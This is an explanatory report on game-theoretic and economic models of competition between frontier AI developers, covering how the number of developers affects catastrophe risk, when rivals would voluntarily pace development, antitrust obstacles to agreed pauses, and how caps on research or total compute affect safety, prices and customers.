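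Each developer would therefore choose the same research share whether there were two or five, but five would produce two and a half times as much total hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, total risk rises with each added developer. He notes that this is a numerical result for his scenario and need not hold in general.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, developers decide how loosely to restrict their systems, and looser restrictions improve a developer's chance of winning. A catastrophe happens if any system exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so the risk depends only on the least restricted system.

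All developers end up with the same level of restriction. A developer that is more careful than a rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match the rival's. The developer that values winning most determines how loose the common level is.

Polborn gives a formula for the case in which risk rises in proportion to looseness. If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a small advantage nearly decides the contest, the probability of a catastrophe is about 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. If the contest is much less decisive, the probability falls from about 7 percent with two developers to 3 percent with ten.

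A developer gains less from loosening its restrictions when it has more rivals, for the same reason that each developer in a Tullock contest then spends less. Its loss from loosening them hardly shrinks, because a catastrophe that kills its owners is just as bad for them however many rivals also die. These figures describe the safest stable outcome. Every developer adopting minimal restrictions is also always a stable outcome, and it is the only one if the contest is decisive enough.

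The disagreement is largely about how risks from different developers combine. If each developer's systems can fail in their own way, each extra developer adds risk. If all developers are approaching the same unknown threshold, an extra developer that stays level with the rest adds no risk. Frontier models use similar methods, which favors the second view, but a theft or an accident at one company can happen independently of the others, which favors the first.

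*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that similar technology among companies makes premature deployment more likely when the first mover has an advantage. It also found that competition can produce too little deployment, because companies may wait for a rival to deploy first so they can learn from what happens.

### When developers divide a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that share one pool of resources, whereas in Gan's model an extra developer brings its own chips. Each developer splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety. With more developers, the industry moves more of the pool from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

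Polborn co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one, but they make opposite predictions about the effect of having more developers. The newer setup fits a merger or a breakup, where companies combine or divide the chips they have, while Gan's fits a new entrant that builds its own data centers. A regulator therefore needs to know where a new developer's resources come from before relying on either model's prediction.

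Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of developers, below which a developer expects to gain from reaching AGI and above which developers keep racing even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. A greater risk of catastrophe does not necessarily restrain developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it widens the range of conditions under which they deploy at an expected loss. In Gan's model, more danger slows the race by making delay more valuable, as long as the contest stays equally decisive.

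Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous on arrival depends on whether the number of developers is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may improve safety, especially when there are few developers, because they can then pursue safety as well as speed. A cap on resources could therefore delay AGI but reduce the safety work done before it arrives. Dziuda suggests having few competitors and giving them enough support to pursue both safety and speed.

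This is the most serious objection to a compute or spending cap in these models, because it applies particularly to a small industry. The critical number of developers could be two or ten, depending on the size of the prize and the difficulty of safety, and nobody knows whether today's number is above or below it.

### When only one developer slows down

A common rule requires an agreement or a law, but a single developer can slow down at any time. Gan held one of three developers at a lower research share and let the other two respond.

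| Research share of the restrained developer | Response of its two rivals | Catastrophe probability | If all three adopted the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If only one of the three developers limits itself, it achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. One developer in three would be unlikely to achieve much more than a third, although Gan stresses how small the share is.

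The bigger problem is how much that developer would lose. Under Gan's contest formula, a developer that drops to 0.06 percent while its rivals continue at 35 percent arrives about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. It also gets only its own share of the benefit from a safer world, so its shareholders would have good reason to object.

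The rivals' response in the table is also uncertain, though in Gan's model restraint is more likely to slow rivals when there are fewer developers. After a small act of restraint, rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two developers, N(N − 2) is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, it is 3, the value of Π/B that Gan assumed, so small acts of restraint have no effect on rivals. With four, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than eight times as valuable as each developer's existing business. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a company that credibly commits to caution induces its rivals to slow down as well.

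### What the numbers depend on

Four inputs to Gan's main scenario are judgments that come from the worked example in the AI Futures Project's plan for pacing the American frontier. They are the 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies and the productivity of safety research. He chose the productivity value so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent.

He repeated the calculation for a catastrophe probability of 25 percent at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, with 0.72 percent of compute used for research. The value of a month at the racing pace is 1.7 percent, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. On average, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap in risk, so ignoring the danger to others is now the larger problem.

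If the probability is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces a race at a 50 percent share, because what developers lose by waiting and their disregard for others' losses already push them above that share. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan points out that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than estimates that allow for slower paths. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. If κ stays at 0.075, developers then race at the 95 percent ceiling.

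Safety effort does not respond to anything in the model. In reality, a developer might spend more on safety as its systems become more dangerous, or less as rivals catch up. Gan tests one version of this by requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety. The developers then raise their research share to 75 percent, and the catastrophe probability falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With a common rule on research as well, it would be 4.1 percent. This suggests that laws requiring safety work may reduce risk much less if they do not also limit speed. However, the result depends on the model giving no value to serving customers, since all the extra research compute is taken from that use.

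The developers in the model are also identical. None starts with a lead, more chips or better algorithms, so the model cannot show how a Chinese developer half a year behind would respond, or whether a leader would accept a rule that suits trailing developers. Each developer chooses its research share once and never changes it in response to news about a rival.

The common rule leaves out people outside the industry. They would lose far more in a catastrophe than the developers' owners would, which is a reason to go even slower, but they would also wait years longer for medical advances and cheaper services, which is a reason to go faster. The 69 months are therefore what the three companies would choose for themselves under the scenario's assumptions, and a government would need its own reasons to adopt that figure.

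Gan's paper is a preprint from November 2026. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text. He checked all of it himself and takes responsibility for the result. The racing condition is short enough to verify by hand, but the percentages in the tables depend on the code.

### A cap on research and a cap on money

In Gan's model, a cap on the research share has to be tight to achieve much. The following figures illustrate this for a cap that binds every developer. The months for the 5 and 10 percent shares come from applying his formula.

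| Research share under the cap | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 25% | 22 | 66% |
| 10% | 28 | 52% |
| 5% | 33 | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The effect of a given cap also depends on the number of developers. A cap of 25 percent would not restrain two developers that race with a research share of 11 percent. Four or five developers that race at 95 percent would have to cut their share by almost three quarters, and the risk would fall from 81 to 66 percent. Similarly, in the Tullock contest, a spending target that restrained three developers had no effect on two.

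A cap could limit the amount of research compute instead of its share, for example by holding each developer's research compute at its starting level while its total compute grows. Gan does not report this case, but his equations give a takeoff period of about 32 months and a catastrophe probability of about 63 percent. Capping the share at 7.7 percent gives a slightly shorter takeoff period, 30 months, but a lower catastrophe probability, 47 percent.

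The difference comes from the timing of the delay. A low research share slows developers most early on, when they have few chips, and the safety knowledge gained in those months makes every later stage safer. A frozen amount hardly slows them at first but slows them increasingly as their unused chips accumulate. This ranking depends on Gan's assumption that a month of safety research is worth as much early as late. If late months matter most, as the AI Futures Project believes, the frozen amount could be the better rule.

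Gan's model is of little use for studying a spending cap, because the developers in it have no budget, pay nothing for chips, and gain compute at the same rate whatever they do. A spending cap would slow that growth but let developers decide what to give up.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. A cap of 25 percent on the research share forces it to move 25 units out of research. A cap of 55 units on total compute, which sounds much stricter, lets it keep all of its research and safety work if it drops its customers. Few companies could afford that for long, since customers pay for the chips, but a developer with patient investors might come close to doing it. Below 55 units, even that developer would have to cut research or safety, and a racing developer has a strong incentive to protect research.

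Jensen and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both model speed and safety as competing for one limited supply of resources, and both find conditions under which fewer resources mean more danger. A regulator could exempt safety research from a spending cap to avoid this, but developers would then have an incentive to label capability research as safety research.

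## Whether a few developers would hold back without a cap

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and never react to each other, but real developers can watch their rivals and respond, which is easier when there are only two or three. Each developer also bears a larger part of the shared loss than it would if there were many.

Some developers say they would hold back if the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

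### Racing and pacing

In their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without enforcement. In their model, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

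There is no danger while the more capable developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe can end both developers' profits at any moment, and the hazard tends to rise the further that developer goes. During a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

Developer i, with capability A_i and a rival at A_j, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j).

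Each developer's progress raises its own profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

Under the racing strategy, both developers always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, developers that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are moderately above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A developer that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides how far to go before waiting.

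### When pacing is worth more

Suppose both developers start exactly at the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If they pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without any danger, so each business is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

times its current annual profit. If they race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a catastrophe may end them. Each business is then worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ),

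where λ is the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the true hazard, which may rise over time. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the developers give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1 a year, the effective hazard has to be at least 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in each year of racing.

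This condition compares what the two developers would earn if they always acted together. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for whether the developers would keep pacing in equilibrium, when each chooses for itself. The numbers below assume that α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

| Effective hazard | Range in the example, per year | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
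| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as the payoff condition. A developer that races earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does, because it faces the same danger and its rival can't be more capable than in a joint race. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either developer can gain by switching from pacing to racing.

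The upper cutoff comes from the case where a developer is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By pacing, the leader can keep the frontier safe until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not it paces, so pacing is worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than (1 − g)α.

Between the cutoffs, developers can get stuck in a race that neither wants. With a discount rate of 0.15 and a constant hazard of 0.10 above the threshold, each business is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both developers pace, and only 6.7 times if both race. Each developer prefers to pace if it expects the other to pace, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a label that does not quite fit here, because in a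 prisoner's dilemma each side would race even if it were sure that the other would hold back.

This middle range is widest when developers mostly take profits from each other. If β were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.025 and the upper one would stay at 0.15.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The low bar of 0.05 a year assumes slow profit growth. If a year of racing doubled both developers' profits, α − β would be 0.69 and the bar would rise to about 0.35 a year, or a 29 percent chance of catastrophe in a year. Gan's milder scenario, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, implies an average hazard of about 0.19 a year, which is well above 0.05 but well below 0.35. The model is also less plausible at such growth rates, because it requires developers to discount the future faster than their joint profits grow.

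Nobody has measured g either. Faster safety progress favors pacing. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.02 and 0.06, so only pacing would be stable at a hazard of 0.10. Public funding for safety research might therefore partly substitute for a cap. But Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

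In the model, both developers know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about which systems are safe, so a developer that believes it is holding back may look to its rival like it is racing.

Whether developers hold back also depends on how far they have already gone beyond what is safe. With a constant hazard of 0.10, developers that are level with each other would wait up to about 3.2 years for safety to catch up. If the wait would be longer, they race under the pacing strategy, because a long pause would still expose them to danger and would reduce their growth. Developers that are already far beyond what is safe may therefore not pause voluntarily.

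### Threats and imitation

Developers can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. Under this strategy, known as a grim trigger, both pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this sustains permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above that level the threat is not credible, because a developer would rather slow down than carry it out.

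The threat is crude because a developer has to endanger itself to punish its rival. If it mistook an ordinary training run for a violation, it would start the race that both wanted to avoid. Also, when r + λ is less than α, as in the example, an equilibrium in which developers take turns at risky development can earn both of them more than pacing does. Developers could therefore cooperate successfully and still put everybody else in too much danger.

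There is a little experimental evidence on how people respond to a rival's caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 participants in a game with at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

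Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent had no detectable effect on how often participants chose unsafe development, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. However, the odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the rival had just made one. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was weaker. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and each player's risk affected only that player, whereas the danger of a catastrophe is shared. Still, the results suggest that both restraint and recklessness can spread from one rival to the other.

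With more than two developers, restraint is harder to coordinate. *Racing to Ruin* extends one of its results to any number of firms. If everyone sees each stop immediately, each firm can stop expecting the next to follow, until all have stopped. This works only if every firm does follow, and in Gan's model with three developers, a small act of restraint by one has no effect on the other two.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

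Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of a breach late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag of L years before a new system becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger. A developer that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. It keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

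The following limits come from applying their formula to the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

A lag of a few months would matter here only if pacing were barely better than racing. The figures are only as reliable as the assumptions about profits behind them, but it is plausible that secrecy does the most harm when developers have little to gain from pacing.

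Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They mention embedded evaluators, such as staff of the research group METR, who would track a company's unreleased systems. The first step of Amodei's plan therefore has a second purpose, since an evaluator who reports to rivals or a regulator shortens the lag.

More transparency does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, each developer learns of its rival's stop after a random delay, and the rival may be a type that never stops. In one illustration, the hazard is very high and a developer sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If we read the model's unit of time as a year, the two can still coordinate on stopping together when the average delay is more than about 2.3 years. When it is between about seven months and 2.3 years,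 they always race. A developer loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped when news arrives faster, so neither wants to stop without proof. Below about seven months, a willing rival would respond quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

### What a cap would add

Where racing and pacing are both stable, a cap can lead developers to expect pacing from each other. If each developer believes the others will comply, and can see whether they do, complying is in its own interest even without a fine. In the simple benchmark contest, by contrast, every developer would like to exceed the cap even when all the others obey it. But racing remains stable if developers doubt that the others will comply, so a regulator would need convincing enforcement at the start.

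If pacing fails because of long lags, developers face a true prisoner's dilemma. They would all vote for the cap, but each would break it if it could do so undetected. Inspecting their internal systems would then matter more than the size of the fines.

Below the lower cutoff, developers prefer to race even as a group. With a hazard of 0.03 in the example, racing makes a business worth 12.5 times its annual profit instead of 10. Breaking the cap would therefore raise a developer's value by at least a quarter, and the expected penalty would have to exceed that gain to deter it. A cap would also have to be justified by the harm to people outside the industry, which the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore.

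It is hard to tell which situation frontier AI is in. Some executives call for a slowdown while their companies keep racing, which is what the model predicts when all developers would be better off pacing but none trusts the others to do so. But executives who only wanted to look responsible would say the same things.

### Whether developers may agree to slow down

Developers that wanted to escape a race would naturally talk to each other about it, but antitrust law makes this risky. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms (the "rule of reason"), but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including plain agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category,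 because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety might not be a valid defense even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who are not parties to any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

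A developer that slows down on its own faces much less legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. The strategies in Fudenberg and Koh's model seem to count as acting alone, because each developer only watches its rival and responds. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would make a slowdown more reliable, but they would also help to prove an agreement. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor that can trigger pauses. Even then, one company's failed evaluation would hold back another company's products.

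Public statements can be enough to attract a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down on its own. The public replies they cite may fall well short of an agreement.

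American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that on 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern but suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

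Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq cautions that this statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. An agreement to limit the pace of development is much harder to defend than a conversation about safety. Existing protections for joint research, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, would only partly cover such an agreement, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

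European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. Developers would have to argue that safer AI counts as progress even if it arrives later.

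In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for limiting technical development by agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. The comparison with an AI slowdown is imperfect, because a slowdown would aim to make products safer. The Commission issued new guidance in the third quarter of 2026, but The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes it as dealing with dominant companies that exclude rivals, a separate issue from agreements between competitors.

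A cap set by law would largely avoid the American antitrust problem. Felstead points out that companies obeying a binding legal mandate are plainly not conspiring. Even developers willing to hold back may therefore need a government to impose the limit.

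## What a cap does to prices, entry and profits

A cap set by law would spare developers an antitrust suit, but it could still have the effects that antitrust law exists to prevent. Frontier developers do research and also sell AI services, and when a market has few sellers, they tend to sell too little and charge too much. Developers may therefore be serving too few customers even if they are doing too much research, and a cap on their total compute would reduce both research and sales.

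### When a few sellers do harm

The usual economic remedy for pollution is a tax on each unit equal to the harm it does, so that sellers count the harm as a cost. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that the case for this tax depends on strong competition. A monopolist already sells too little, and the tax makes it sell even less, which can leave society worse off than no tax.

Suppose that buyers take q units at a price of 10 − q, that each unit costs 2 to produce, and that each does 2 of harm to outsiders. The last unit should be worth its full cost of 4, so the best output is 6. Now let n equal sellers each choose how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. If a seller sells x and its rivals sell Y, one more unit adds 10 − Y − 2x to its revenue, and the seller stops when this equals its cost of 2. For equal sellers Y is (n − 1)x, so each sells 8/(n + 1) and together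 they sell

8n/(n + 1).

| Sellers | Output | Price | Net benefit | Net benefit with a tax of 2 | Best tax per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 13.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.67 | 17.8 | 16 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 16.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 3.33 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.73 | 17.2 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Very many | 8 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 2 |

In this example, a monopolist and many competing firms give equally bad results, because the monopolist sells 2 units too few and the competing firms together sell 2 too many. Taxing the monopolist lowers net benefit from 16 to 13.5. The regulator should instead pay the monopolist 4 per unit to produce more, even though every unit does harm.

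A cap has the same problem. One or two sellers already sell a total of less than 6, so any cap that restrained them would lower net benefit. With more than three sellers, a cap at 6 gives the best result, but with five it raises net benefit by only 0.2, or about 1 percent.

That small gain comes with a large transfer from buyers to sellers. With five sellers, the cap raises the price from 3.33 to 4, which costs buyers 4.2 and earns sellers 3.1, while outsiders suffer 1.3 less harm. The sellers would prefer a tighter cap. At 4 units, the amount a monopolist would produce, their combined profit would be 16, compared with 8.9 without a cap, but net benefit would fall to 16.

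The number of sellers matters less when the harm is large. If there are n sellers and each unit does harm h, a cap can help whenever h is greater than 8/(n + 1), which is 4 for a monopolist and 2.67 for two sellers. Anyone who thinks each unit noticeably raises the risk of a catastrophe will put h well above these values and want a cap even if there is only one seller.

### Limiting research or limiting all compute

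In Buchanan's argument, the harm comes from the same output that customers buy. Much of the danger in frontier AI comes from research instead, so a regulator can reduce that danger without reducing service to customers.

Suppose only research is dangerous. Two developers sell to customers under the same demand curve and also compete for a research prize of 24 in a Tullock contest. Each unit of compute costs 2. Without a cap, each developer uses 3 units for research and 2.67 to serve customers. The regulator wants to halve the compute used for research.

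| Rule for each developer | Total research | Total customer service | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6 | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| At most 3.5 units of compute for all uses | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| At most 1.5 units of research, chips bought as needed | 3 | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| At most 1.5 units of research, chips already bought | 3 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

Under a cap on total compute, a developer cuts both research and service to customers until the last unit of compute earns the same in each. A cap that halves research also cuts the compute serving customers to 4 units, the amount a monopolist would sell. A limit on research alone leaves customers as well off as before, at least until the lost research would have given them better models. If the developers have already paid for their chips, they shift some from research to serving customers, and the price falls. Each developer still leaves 0.83 units idle, because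 selling more would reduce its revenue.

A cap on research compute therefore suits an industry with few sellers better than a cap on total compute, provided auditors can tell research from customer use.

It is unclear how much frontier developers limit sales to keep prices high. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that these developers have little lasting power over customers. Roughly four companies lead, but six months later others offer models that are about as good, cost a fraction as much to train and are often free to use. A shortage of chips may also limit sales more than any wish to keep prices high. Anthropic states in its registration statement, cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity. If chips are what limits sales, a cap on total compute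 would still raise prices, because it would make the shortage worse.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's plan would limit research by requiring companies to use their compute for other things. It could begin with a temporary pause in training, during which companies could use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would then resume training but would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to two uses, for example 70 percent to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research.

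Companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. If a company used this compute to make its models more capable, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, not decide whether it counted as safety research.

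The drawback is that companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments for fear of leaks. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked. At that level, companies would do little damage even if they used the whole share for capabilities.

The customer share also has loopholes. A company could let an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy that data. The plan would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors with extensive internal access would check compliance, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

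Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk itself, perhaps to 1 percent a month as judged by several outside assessors, but considers this harder to run well. Neither rule limits the number of chips, so neither would directly raise prices.

Under the full minimum shares, a company may use at most 5 units of compute for other research for every 70 it gives to customers. A company that wants to do more of this research has to serve more customers, which counteracts both the race and the tendency to sell too little. But a company determined to race might sell below cost so that it can do more research, and that would hurt smaller rivals that depend on revenue from customers.

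The AI Futures Project expects companies to keep earning revenue this way, but the extra sales may add little. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model output is just above one. At an elasticity of exactly one, revenue stays the same however much the industry sells. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026. If the whole industry raised that share from 27 to 70 percent, prices would have to fall by about 60 percent. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because demand may respond more strongly in the long run and free users might count toward the minimum.

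### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two sources in a companion to his racing model. The companion uses the same scenario but has only one developer, which starts with 50 percent of its compute in research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in customer service. A regulator minimizes the chance of catastrophe, but it can't delay any capability by more than 12 months or take more than a fixed amount of service from customers. In the main case, this limit is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

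If the compute for safety comes from customers, every capability arrives on time, but customers get less service until the takeoff period ends. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the takeoff period to end, when the developer can offer them the compute it no longer needs for capability research. The delay does give safety researchers more time. At the allocation Gan examines, moving a little compute from capability research to safety reduces cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than moving the same amount from customers.

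Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from research depends on how much of it customers will get at the end. If they will get 95 percent, they lose a lot from delay. For each unit of service they lose, taking compute from customers reduces cumulative hazard by 0.084, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. But chips built for training may be poorly suited to serving customers. If customers would get only 45 percent, they lose little from delay, and taking compute from research reduces the hazard by 0.111 per unit of lost service. The two sources are equally good at 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the funding threshold.

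A higher threshold favors taking compute from research:

| Change to the main scenario | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97.4% |
| Research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 75.2% |
| The value of customer service rises with its fourth root instead of its square root | 239.9% |
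| The service budget is 34.5% instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 60.9% |

Losing one percentage point of compute slows research less when research has more compute. If researchers can learn a lot about safety without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use, extra time helps them more and extra compute helps them less. Taking compute from customers also does more harm the less they have left, which explains the effects of the fourth root and of the larger service budget. The initial probability of catastrophe does not affect the threshold.

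When research has more than 64 percent of compute, compute should be taken from research, regardless of how much customers can use later. OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development, but only about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users, internal use and some safety work. An elasticity of demand near one also implies that customers' benefits diminish much faster than under the square-root assumption. Gan's main scenario favors taking compute from customers if they can use nearly all of it later, but the evidence he cites tends to favor taking it from research.

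If customers alone bear the loss and the shares stay constant, the service budget allows a safety share of 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Varying the share over time lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss of service. The developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and is back to 5 percent by the time it has covered half the capability range. This works better because early safety research protects against all later hazards, and early compute is worth less to customers because there are fewer chips and the models are weaker.

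At this budget, also allowing cuts to research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. Having customers give up six times as much service would lower the probability from 30 to 21 percent, even if they could use all the freed compute later. In a milder scenario that starts at 25 percent, the well-timed rule that cuts customers' service lowers the probability to 14 percent.

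This developer has no rival to race, and in the model its research can never exceed half of its compute. Racing developers may meet a safety minimum by taking compute from customers, as they did in Gan's other model. That is a good reason to combine the safety minimum with a minimum share for customers, as the AI Futures Project's plan does.

### How a cap could protect incumbents

The two critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite on the protection of incumbents have very different politics. One of them, the writer Cory Doctorow, distrusts the large technology companies and places the AI bubble in a long line of "pump-and-dump swindles" created by monopolists (Doctorow 2026). On his blog, Pluralistic, he rejects the conclusion that governments should stop regulating and argues for stopping monopolies before they become more powerful than the state.

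In the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz defends open-source AI as critical for security, innovation and competition. His firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the rules for AI.

Other critics object mainly to licensing and to restrictions on open models. Horowitz's partner Marc Andreessen warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", as Fortune (2023) reported. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's safety proposals to letting drug companies write approval rules that keep generic drugs off the market.

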